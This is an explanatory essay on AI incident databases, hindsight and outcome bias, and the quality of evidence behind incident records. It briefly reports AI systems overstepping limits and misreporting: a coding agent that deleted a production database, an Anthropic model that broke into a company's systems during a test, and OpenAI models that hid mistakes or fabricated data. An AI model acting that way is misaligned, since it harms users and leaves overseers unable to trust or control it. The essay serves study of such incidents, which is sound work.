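# Turning AI incident records into lessons that change practice

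## What AI incident records contain and what they are meant to teach

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or a near miss. Several organisations collect such events in public databases, including a wrongful arrest after a false face match, a court filing with invented precedents, and a robotaxi that drove into a flooded road. They hope that people who build and run AI systems will read about past failures and stop repeating them. Aviation did something similar with great success. Whether a short database entry can do the same for AI depends a good deal on what happens after it is published.

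### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the best known of these collections. Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer, began work on it in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power systematically collected their failures and used them to improve safety. AI systems were already hurting people, but companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, helped launch the database in late 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor co-founded for the purpose, now runs it.

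AI incident records take one of their models and some of their vocabulary from aviation. In *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement for the AI Incident Database (AIID), McGregor gives the example of a small cockpit fire. Aviation calls it an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first. The AIID uses "incident" for both harm and near harm. Aviation studies both incidents and accidents, and McGregor credits decades of improvements prompted by incidents with cutting deaths eightyfold since 1970. Another model is computer security's public list of known software vulnerabilities, which gives each one a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

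The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on aviation's archive of accident records, but it has no investigators to supply its records and no regulator to act on them. After a plane crash in the United States, a federal agency sends investigators to recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, and a regulator can ground the aircraft. The AIID relies on volunteers who submit news articles and editors who read them.

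The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. It held slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022. Editors added 148 between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, and by late September the newest entry on the front page was number 1697. Entry numbers only approximate the total, because editors sometimes merge duplicates and retire a number.

The growth in recorded incidents also doesn't measure how often AI does harm. The summer 2026 batch contains many election deepfakes from Kosovo because, as Atherton explains, a few reports from there prompted a deliberate search of older local press coverage. Another country with as many deepfakes but no such search would hardly appear in the records.

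### What the terms mean

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the definitions that the database's editors use. An incident requires a specific event, an alleged harm or near harm, and an AI system that mattered to it. To decide whether the system mattered, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Florida police's 2024 arrest of a commercial crabber, reportedly after a false facial recognition match, met all three conditions. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked.

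An issue is a hazard that has not yet produced a known event. For example, researchers showed that small alterations to a street sign can fool an image classifier. The AIID files this weakness as an issue until somebody exploits it on a real road. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category because such submissions had been accumulating in the review queue and fit no existing category.

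The same paper added a category called the variant, which is a new incident that involves the same system as a known one, with similar causes and harm. The AIID has a record of an AI medical scribe (software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes) that reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's file. If the same product made the same error in a second patient's file for the same reason, that would be a variant. McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to produce failures faster than before and hoped that large sets of variants would become test data for safety checks.

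A source report is a document about an incident, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. A record is the database's own short account of the incident, based on source reports. Record 1424 concerns a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's production database and its backups. One source report for this record is a first-person blog post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). A prominent incident can have many more source reports. Record 1627, about an Anthropic model that reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security test, had sixteen in the AI Incident Database.

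Finally, a response is an action someone takes because of the incident. After a robotaxi struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, in December 2025, the city suspended the service.

A typical record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. It does not contain a finding of cause. Atherton and McGregor stress that the AIID collects public allegations without judging them, and that a system's presence in a record does not prove that it was defective or solely responsible. They also ask editors to leave out analysis and any technical claim that the sources do not establish. This is surely the right policy for an archive that rests mostly on press coverage, but it means that an engineer who wants to know why something failed must look elsewhere. The source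 reports may help. An investigation report, a full account by a body that had access to logs, witnesses or the system itself, is more useful, but few AI incidents have one.

### Other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the largest collection. Its monitor automatically gathers events from news articles and listed about 18,000 incidents and hazards at the end of September 2026, roughly ten times the AIID's number. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. It covers public disputes about AI systems as well as harmful events.

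The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies incidents from the AIID and adds none of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models read the AIID's source reports and sort the incidents under five classification schemes. One scheme, described in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on thirteen kinds of harm. Users can then search for, say, every case of severe financial loss. The ratings cannot be better than the source reports, and MIT advises readers to treat any trend as indicative only.

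AI companies have also begun to publish cases. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released six reports of models that had hidden mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission during training or evaluation, and it promised to disclose such behaviour more systematically, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). It disclosed four more cases in October and rated two of them critical, though it had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic's cases often appear in its system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from those cards.

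A company writing about its own system has logs that no journalist has, but it also has the most to lose from a full account. The compilers of that list complain that companies often give so little detail that a case is hard to interpret, so their access to the logs has not yet led to full explanations.

### Failures that came back

The founders of these databases worry about repeated failures. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) lists several pairs of similar failures that happened years apart. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed into stationary emergency vehicles in 2018, and one hit a stationary road works vehicle in 2022. The AIID's records contain another pair. McGregor's launch announcement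 cited a wrongful arrest in 2019 after a facial recognition error, and the Florida crabber was arrested five years later.

Feffer and colleagues think a major source of such repeats is that developers have not heard of the earlier case, so they fail to imagine a similar one in their own product. This is plausible for a small firm entering a new market, but much less so for Tesla, which almost certainly knew what its own cars had hit. The gorilla episode was world news, so it would be surprising if nobody who worked on image recognition at Meta had heard of it. Ignorance of the earlier failures probably doesn't explain these repeats.

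Paired incidents may have matching headlines but different causes, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat a link between two records as proof of a common cause. The pairs also do not show how common repetition is, because they come from people who were looking for resemblances. When a team reads about an old failure and avoids it, there is no incident to record, so incident databases cannot show whether such successes are common or rare.

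### Blame stories and causal lessons

If companies repeat failures that they already know about, one possible reason lies in what people take away from the first case. Consider an invented incident:

A city benefits office stopped a disabled man's payments after an AI system flagged his claim as suspicious. He had only moved house. He lost his flat before the office restored his payments.

One could explain this by saying that the clerk approved the flag without checking it, that the vendor sold a bad product, or that the algorithm made an error. Each of these is a blame story, an account that stops at the fault of a person, a company or a model. A blame story can be true, and perhaps the clerk was careless. But the benefits office in the next city would learn from it only to employ better clerks, and it presumably thinks its clerks are already good.

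A causal lesson states which conditions caused the harm, how they caused it, and what change would make it less likely elsewhere. Here, it might read as follows. The system treated a change of address as a sign of fraud. The clerk's screen showed a warning without a reason. Office rules required staff to stop payment before checking the claim, so a wrongly flagged claimant fell behind on rent before anyone had opened the file. Continuing payment until a person has checked the claim would make this harm less likely in any office, whatever software it uses.

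The conditions in that account are contributing factors, meaning that without any one of them the harm would have been less likely or less severe. None of them appears in the two-sentence version. Somebody had to look at the clerk's screen and read the office rules to find them. A 500-character record will therefore seldom contain a lesson about causes, and a reader who has only the record will tend to attribute the harm to whoever it names.

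### From an event to a changed practice

Six things have to go right for the benefits case to change practice in a hospital that uses AI to flag doubtful insurance claims.

1. Somebody records the event. This fails when nobody notices the harm, when only a local paper covers it, or when the organisation keeps quiet, often for fear of lawsuits.
2. Somebody finds the causes. This fails when nobody with access to the system looks, or when the inquiry ends as soon as it has found a culprit.
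3. The right person reads the account. The students whom Feffer and colleagues taught had got their AI news mainly from social media before the class introduced them to the AIID, and there is little reason to think that busy product teams search it unprompted.
4. The reader understands the lesson. A reader may remember the man who lost his flat and forget the rule about stopping payment first, or may come away with nothing more definite than "AI makes mistakes".
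5. The reader recognises the lesson in a new setting, which psychologists call transfer. The hospital has no benefits claimants, and its managers may file the case under welfare policy.
6. Somebody alters something. The reader may have no authority over the payment rules, or the hospital may send round an email asking staff to take care.

The Partnership on AI's launch announcement shows how much the fifth step requires. A Chinese system shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her photograph on the side of a bus. Partnership on AI suggests, rightly, that an engineer building a self-driving car should read this and add pictures of people to the car's safety tests. But the story appears to be about surveillance and public humiliation, and the engineer has to recognize that it also shows how a camera system can mistake an image for a person.

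The sixth step has its own difficulties, even when everybody has understood. In another case from the announcement, police arrested a man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". No technical fix existed at the time, so the best a risk officer could do was label the text clearly as machine translation. That might well help, but only if readers notice the label and doubt what they read.

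The same announcement has the motto "Avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known." Publicity is necessary, but it accomplishes only the first step and part of the third. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all six succeed is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. An archive that captured every event would raise this only to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one step, such as recognising the lesson in a new setting, succeeds only 10% of the time, the overall probability cannot exceed 10%, however much the other steps improve.

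## How knowing the outcome distorts accounts of an incident

People who investigate or write up an AI incident know how it ended, unlike the people who built and ran the system when they made their decisions. Psychologists have studied this gap for fifty years and describe two errors it causes, hindsight bias and outcome bias, which both make an account that blames people easier to believe.

### Two different errors

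Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Outcome bias leads them to judge the same decision, and the person or procedure behind it, more harshly when the result is worse.

Suppose the clerk in the benefits office approved forty fraud flags that month, each after the same quick look, and only one led to a man losing his flat. A reviewer with hindsight bias opens that man's file and thinks the change of address made the mistake obvious. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the mistake was not obvious, yet still call this approval negligent and the other thirty-nine acceptable.

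A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If the reviewer has all the facts about the decision, letting the result change the verdict is a bias. Experimenters therefore give reviewers the same facts and vary only the outcome.

Learning from experience also looks much like hindsight bias. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish the two by how the new knowledge is used. A doctor who sees a tumour on today's X-ray should use that knowledge to plan treatment, but it is unfair to say that a colleague should have seen the tumour on last year's X-ray, which looks clear to the unaided eye. Similarly, the benefits office should change its payment rules now that it knows what they can do. Whether its managers should have known this a year ago is a separate and much harder question.

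The bias may even be a by-product of learning. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) taught people facts about some objects in a domain. Participants then made better estimates for new objects, but they also remembered their own earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate this work. If the bias is a by-product of learning, it probably can't be removed altogether from people who are learning something.

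### How hindsight bias arises

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three beliefs: a false memory of one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), and a belief about one's own abilities ("I knew it would happen"). They admit that the evidence for this division is sparse, but it is useful because different processes seem to contribute to each belief.

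False memories come largely from the way people store new information. Learning how something ended strengthens the memories that fit the ending and leaves the others inactive. In an experiment by Linda Carli that Roese and Vohs describe, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those readers misremembered details in ways that fitted the rape. Similarly, an investigator who interviews staff after an AI incident should expect them to recall the odd outputs that pointed towards the failure more readily than the thousands of ordinary ones.

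People come to feel that an event had to happen by explaining it. They want a causal story, and the more coherent the story, the more inevitable the ending seems. When they can't find a satisfying explanation, hindsight bias tends not to appear. Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people readily see that many causes could lead to many results in the future, but once they know the result, they trace it to one or a few causes and forget how much was chance.

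Because a causal lesson gives a coherent explanation, a clearly written one may well strengthen the impression that the harm was bound to happen. That is a reason to write that a condition made the harm more likely, and to mention occasions when the same condition did no damage.

People who can quickly think of reasons for an outcome also tend to mistake that ease for certainty. Motives matter too, because most people prefer an orderly world to a random one and want to think well of themselves. Someone who had control over a failure often protects their self-esteem by insisting that nobody could have seen it coming, while a bystander can look clever by claiming to have seen it all along. Studies of bad outcomes have produced contradictory results, and Roese and Vohs offer this difference in control as one possible explanation. If they are right, a company's own account of an AI failure will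 tend to understate how foreseeable it was, and outside commentary will tend to overstate it.

One consequence of knowing the outcome is what Roese and Vohs call myopia, in which people settle on the first cause that comes to mind and stop looking. Because people usually explain events by what somebody intended or did, that first cause tends to be a person. Roese and Vohs's own example leaves out steps in how an accident happened. They attribute the Concorde crash of July 2000 to a piece of metal that the engine sucked in from the runway, but French investigators found that the metal strip cut a tyre and a piece of rubber then struck the wing hard enough to rupture a fuel tank.

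Knowing the outcome also makes teams overconfident. A team that believes it could have predicted the last failure sees little need to change how it looks for the next one. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

### How strong the effect is

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes how participants read about a nineteenth-century war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told different groups that different endings were the real one, and did not tell a control group how the war ended. Everyone then judged how likely each ending had been. People rated the ending they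 had been told as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

All the groups had the same background facts, but each was told that a different ending was true. The facts therefore cannot explain why each group found its own ending the likely one.

Two later reviews that pooled many studies found that knowing the outcome has a modest effect on people's estimates, much smaller than popular accounts of hindsight sometimes suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate. Guilbault, Bryant, Brockway and Posavac (2004) combined 95 and found an average effect of d = .39, which means that the two groups' averages differed by 0.39 standard deviations. The results are close, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35. If estimates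 follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome would give an estimate above the average of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a very close replication with 890 people and found a larger effect than the pooled averages. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists that effect as d = 0.60. In a preregistered study also called *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12.

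The register lists another failure, by Pinto (2024). Its description closely resembles the Brazilian one, down to the added questions about depression. The two may share data, so it would be rash to count them as two failures against one success. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect in the Brazilian abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is also odd because it excludes zero and is not centred on 0.12. A missing minus sign would explain at least why it excludes zero.

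Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, each had about 86 people, and a comparison of two such groups would miss a true effect of .39 about one time in four. Sample size does not explain why the pooled estimate was so low. Overall, the older literature and the larger replication make it likely that the effect is real, but the Brazilian study is a good reason not to rely on any particular figure for its size. Judging a war that participants had probably never heard of is also quite different from reviewing an incident, where people have jobs and reputations at stake.

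### Worse results, more blame

*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on hospital incidents that comes closer to the work of an investigator. The researchers recruited 212 people through social media: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three invented incidents based on real ones, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose. For each incident, they read a description of the events and the findings of an investigation, including the contributing factors. The researchers varied only the patient's outcome, which was little or no harm, severe harm, or death. Every participant saw one incident with each outcome.

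Participants rated how responsible the staff were on a scale from 1 to 5. The staff did exactly the same things in each version, but the average rating was 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm, 3.16 after severe harm and 3.25 after a death. In the statistical model, ratings were 0.26 points higher after a death than after little or no harm (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.41).

Participants also chose up to five recommendations from a list of eight, two of which were punitive. Of the 212 participants, 40 (19%) chose a punitive one when there was little or no harm, 41 did so after severe harm, and 62 (29%) did so after a death. But a score for how much the recommendations as a whole focused on improving the system, such as its equipment or procedures, fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant.

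The outcome had its largest effect on whether people wanted an investigation. They rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 when the incident was harmless and 4.73 when it caused harm. The conditions that caused the incident were the same in both versions, so an investigator could have learned just as much from the harmless one.

Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed close to 4 out of 5 whatever happened to the patient. Lea and colleagues suggest hindsight bias may have kept the ratings high. This is possible, but their experiment could not test it, because every participant knew something had gone wrong. A test would need another group to read about the same events and judge what was likely to happen next.

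The figures from Lea and colleagues show that experts blamed staff less than the public did whatever the outcome, which is slightly different from their conclusion that expertise reduces outcome bias. In Lea (2025), *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, the doctoral thesis that contains the same study, the gap in responsibility ratings between the public and experts is 0.85 points for experts with a clinical background and 1.01 for those without one. Both gaps are more than three times the effect of a patient's death. But the share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 15% after little or no harm to 24% after a death, about as steep a rise as the public's, from 25% to 34%. The experts' rise is uncertain because it amounts to only four people. Lea and colleagues report no test of whether the outcome affected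 experts' judgments less than other people's.

People's own experience of safety incidents affected how responsible they held staff more than the patient's outcome did. Those who had suffered from an incident, or whose close relatives had, rated staff half a point more responsible than others did. Organisations may want to consider this when choosing who sits on a review, but it is hardly a reason to exclude victims, who may know things that nobody else does.

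The experiment has limits. Nearly four in five participants were women, all were recruited through one social media platform, and they judged alone, whereas teams often handle serious incidents. Participants who noticed that the three patients had different outcomes may have guessed the purpose and tried to judge them consistently, in which case the true effect could be larger. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects matter because they can build up over the many judgments in one investigation. That is plausible, but nobody has yet followed a real investigation to see whether small effects add up this way.

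### Judges and juries

Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries requires courts to judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. Yet the studies Roese and Vohs review repeatedly find hindsight bias when people judge a defendant's conduct.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) showed that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had then happened. Most of them found the city negligent.

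Knowing the outcome seems to bias professional judges too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described a case to 167 American magistrate judges, told them how the appeal had supposedly turned out, varying the result between judges, and asked which result had been most likely beforehand. The judges tended to pick the result they had been told, although forecasting appeals is close to their daily work.

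The source reports behind AI incident records include court documents. A reader can learn from a finding of negligence what the court decided, and perhaps what evidence it considered, but the finding is weaker evidence that an ordinary developer would have foreseen the harm.

### From the writer's head to the written record

A biased opinion does little damage if it stays in one reviewer's head, but thousands of readers can pick it up from a database entry or an encyclopaedia article. Wikipedia is a good place to look for this bias because it keeps every past version of its articles, so researchers can compare versions written before and after an event.

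Aileen Oeberst, von der Beck and three colleagues compared German Wikipedia articles from before and after 33 events, including elections, official and personal decisions, disasters, sports results and scientific discoveries. For each event they took three versions: the last one before it happened, the first one to mention it, and the one that stood eight weeks later. Ten coders who did not know the research question rated how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely.

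Most articles showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters came to suggest that the event had been likely. This finding rests on only five or six cases, so it needs some caution. In a computer count across all the articles, words that express causes, certainty and insight rose slightly, from 3.15% of the text before the event to 3.49% eight weeks after it.

One of those cases shows how the bias can enter an article that follows the editing rules. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Wikipedia article on the power station gained material about risks of its reactor type that were known before the accident but missing from the earlier version. Wikipedia requires contributors to use reliable sources, leave out their own research and write neutrally, and each new sentence could meet those rules. The bias lay in the choice of which true facts to include. The editors of the AI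 Incident Database work under similar rules, which keep out unsupported claims but do little to prevent this kind of selection. The wording of an accident report can also influence readers, but writers have usually selected the facts before they choose the words.

A later comparison was more favourable to Wikipedia. Researchers surveyed people before and after a state election, and asked others to rate the Wikipedia article as it stood at each time. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias about the result, but the article did not. The researchers also checked that the raters' own hindsight had not produced this difference. This is good evidence that a collaborative encyclopaedia can show less hindsight bias than individuals, but it comes from one election. AI incident records are about harm, so disasters are probably a closer comparison than elections.

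Von der Beck then tested in the laboratory whether writers pass on their own bias. She gave 176 people the same eleven invented newspaper reports about a dam in Spain and told half of them that it had collapsed. Everyone then wrote a Wikipedia-style article under Wikipedia's usual guidelines, either alone or together online. Independent raters judged how far each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by people who knew about the collapse scored 2.49 out of 5 on average, against 1.92 for the others, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Participants who thought the collapse more likely and inevitable also wrote articles that suggested this more strongly. Writing together rather than alone made no difference.

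Neither the guidelines nor a co-author prevented hindsight bias. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) examined the roles of causal information and content policies in one field study and three experiments.

Two other experiments by von der Beck studied readers. In one, 135 people read about a Russian hydroelectric power station. Some also learned that it had suffered an accident, and some of those then read the slanted Wikipedia article. Readers of the article found the accident more inevitable than people who only knew that it had happened (d = 0.62). They did not find it significantly more likely or more foreseeable. But the comparison group read no article, so the extra information or reading time may explain some of the difference.

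The other experiment avoided that problem. In it, 446 people in six countries read either the last version of the Fukushima article from before the disaster or the version from eight weeks after. Those who read the later version rated the disaster 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale and somewhat more foreseeable, but no more inevitable. This is the reverse of the pattern in the Russian case, so it is hard to say which belief an article changes.

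It is also unclear how much of the change was bias. The later Fukushima article contained real facts about the reactor's risks, and readers who learned them from the article should think an accident more likely. Such facts mislead when an article leaves out equally true facts that once made an accident seem unlikely, such as years of safe operation or sensible reasons for thinking a danger remote. AI incident records leave out such facts almost by design. Record 1424, on the coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's production database, leaves many readers thinking that no agent should ever have had such access. Incident databases don't include the other companies that have presumably given agents similar access without losing anything.

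### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it appears to have no effect. In a 1977 experiment that von der Beck describes, Fischhoff explained the bias to participants and asked them to avoid it, but they still showed it. Kamin and Rachlinski also tried an instruction meant to counter the bias in their flood case, and it made no significant difference. This direct evidence is limited and mostly old, but consistent. A paragraph on hindsight bias at the top of an incident form is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

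Considering other outcomes has much better support. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been correct. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective and cite similar results from accounting, political forecasting and legal judgment. Most of these studies used short written cases, so the method's effect on a real investigation, which may last for weeks, is unknown.

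Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire. People who have to produce ten find the task hard and take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three at most.

Imagining how an incident could have turned out differently can make the real ending seem less inevitable. But Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias increases when the imagined alternative supplies a single satisfying cause, as in "if the clerk had checked the file, the man would have kept his flat". Such thoughts are common in incident reviews. A better question for the benefits office would be how the same flag, screen and payment rule could have led to no harm, or what else could have caused the same wrongful stop. For example, the claimant might have phoned the next day, or the office might have stopped his payments over a typing error with no AI involved.

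A third possible way to reduce the bias is to reconstruct what people thought before they knew the outcome. Davies (1987) reported that the bias shrank when people recovered their own earlier perspective. Roese and Vohs add that people remember a judgment better, and distort it less, if they thought it through thoroughly when they made it. The direct evidence for this method is more limited than for considering alternatives, but it suits AI incidents well because development teams leave dated test results, risk assessments, chat messages and release notes, written by people who did not know the outcome. An investigator can read these before interviewing anybody. Before a launch, a team can also write down what it expects to go wrong and how likely it thinks each failure is, which gives a later reviewer a more reliable record than memory. Even so, somebody has to choose which documents to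 quote, and a person who knows the outcome can easily pick out the one email that raised a concern among hundreds that did not.

Having experts or committees review an incident does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis found less of the bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between the two. In most of the studies that von der Beck cites, groups showed about as much bias as individuals, and in one they showed more.

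The most direct remedy is to keep the outcome from the person who judges the decision. A teacher can do this by withholding the end of a case, and the experiments above did it with their comparison groups. Lea and colleagues list it among the measures that researchers should test on investigators. A lead investigator will almost certainly know that a man lost his flat. But a colleague from another team could read the office rules and what the clerk saw on screen without being told the outcome, mixed in with a few files where nothing went wrong, and say which decisions looked unreasonable. If the colleague does not pick out the approval that led to the man losing his flat, the clerk's carelessness is probably not the main thing to explain.

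## Choosing incidents and gathering enough evidence

That kind of blind check requires case files, but for most recorded AI incidents the public has only a few news articles. A curator, the person who picks cases for others to learn from, therefore has to ask early what the evidence for each case could show.

### Which incidents reach a database

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025. Nearly all of their 4,743 source reports came from English-language media. In 35% of the incidents, one of sixteen big technology companies had developed or deployed the system. News outlets also prefer surprising or controversial events, so they are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults its users than a scheduling tool that gives some workers worse shifts.

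The number of source reports for an incident also depends on the habits of a few volunteers. Most people who submit a source report submit only one, but a handful have submitted hundreds. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports, which ranges from 1 to 58 per incident, is therefore a poor guide to how much attention an incident received.

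In their advice to researchers, Atherton and McGregor say they expect the database to contain too many cases from rich countries and prominent companies, and too few harms that happen inside private organisations or through ordinary administration. The man who lost his flat after a benefits office stopped his payments could easily have gone unrecorded. They also warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much people used each system. A product with forty incidents in a billion uses may well be safer than one with two incidents in a thousand.

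A curator can accept some of this, because a case doesn't have to be representative to teach a lesson, as long as it is well documented. But people who learn only from famous cases may think that AI failures are mostly spectacular and happen at large companies, and so look for the wrong things in their own work.

### What the records leave out

*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) compared the information that three public databases collect about AI incidents. The databases tended to record an incident's sector and location, but not enough about its causes, its impact or what anyone did in response. The paper distinguishes the observable characteristics of a failure from its underlying factors. If a car hits a parked fire engine, the collision is observable, while the underlying factor might be software that ignores stationary objects. An investigator may need the system's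 inputs and outputs, its training data, or a log of every change to it to establish that factor.

Even that may not be enough. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) points out that AI failures depend heavily on the setting, that a data update or retraining can introduce a fault long after launch, and that researchers often can't explain a model's behaviour from what they observe.

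*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unavailable facts from unattainable ones. The settings of a company's model are unavailable to a journalist, though the company may know them. If the company didn't keep adequate logs, or somebody destroyed them, the facts are unattainable for everyone, even if a law compels the company to report.

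The severity of an incident can be as uncertain as its cause. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when they began using the algorithm, and hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care.

Paeth and colleagues describe how one of the AIID's classification schemes separates guesses about technical causes from established facts. The person who classifies an incident marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", copies the supporting passage from the source, and gives a reason. Any curator can do the same, which stops people from repeating a plausible guess as fact when they retell the case.

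Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original mission, because media reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistake. They instead use the database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to harm. Most records do lack that technical detail, except where somebody with better access than a reporter has published an account.

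### Which sources reveal causes

The best source on an incident's causes is usually an official investigation, followed by a company's post-mortem (its written analysis of the failure), court records, journalism and social media posts, though each tends to leave something out.

**Official investigations.** An official investigation can uncover causes that news readers may miss. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first such death involving a self-driving car. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators found that the software's designers had also made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. The researcher Carl Macrae used public reports on the crash, including the investigators' own, to identify twenty-four sources of risk, some technical and some organisational or cultural. Investigations like this are slow,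 and few agencies outside transport have the power to carry them out. Their findings may also focus more on matters that the agency can regulate.

Companies' published post-mortems have mostly been disappointing, even though companies have access to their own logs and engineers. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 source reports tagged as such and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. The few that did included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned or would do differently. Post-mortems tend to leave out decisions by senior managers, pressure to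 launch, and anything that might help a claimant in court.

Comments a company gives to a journalist are even weaker evidence. After a sepsis prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the company's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it.

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents and sworn testimony that they would not otherwise publish. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The hearing and the judge's order helped explain the error by revealing that the lawyer who did the research thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and that the firm's legal database gave only limited access to federal cases. But most lawsuits settle before such evidence comes out, and until it does, the public file contains mainly each side's allegations. Courts also focus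 on who broke a legal duty, so their records can leave out causes that didn't involve a breach.

Journalists are independent of the company and are often the only people who interview the victims. They are good at establishing what happened and to whom. But they seldom see the system itself, and a short article has little room to explain a complicated cause.

A social media post may be the only first-hand evidence, and it often appears within hours of the incident. But a screenshot of a shocking answer rarely includes the earlier prompts, the settings, or the attempts that produced nothing unusual. The AIID's editors rank social media posts last among sources and want them only when they are the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate them.

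This order is rough, because the writer's access and motives matter more than the format. The blog post behind Record 1424, about the deleted production database, is a first-person account by somebody involved, so it is closer to a post-mortem than to an ordinary blog post. Atherton and McGregor think the strongest records often combine an institution's own documents with independent reporting. This seems right for identifying causes too, since the institution knows things the reporter couldn't find out, and the reporter has less reason to protect the institution.

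### What the law makes companies report

Legal reporting duties could in principle fill many of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed ones. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) obliges providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment, to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

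- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
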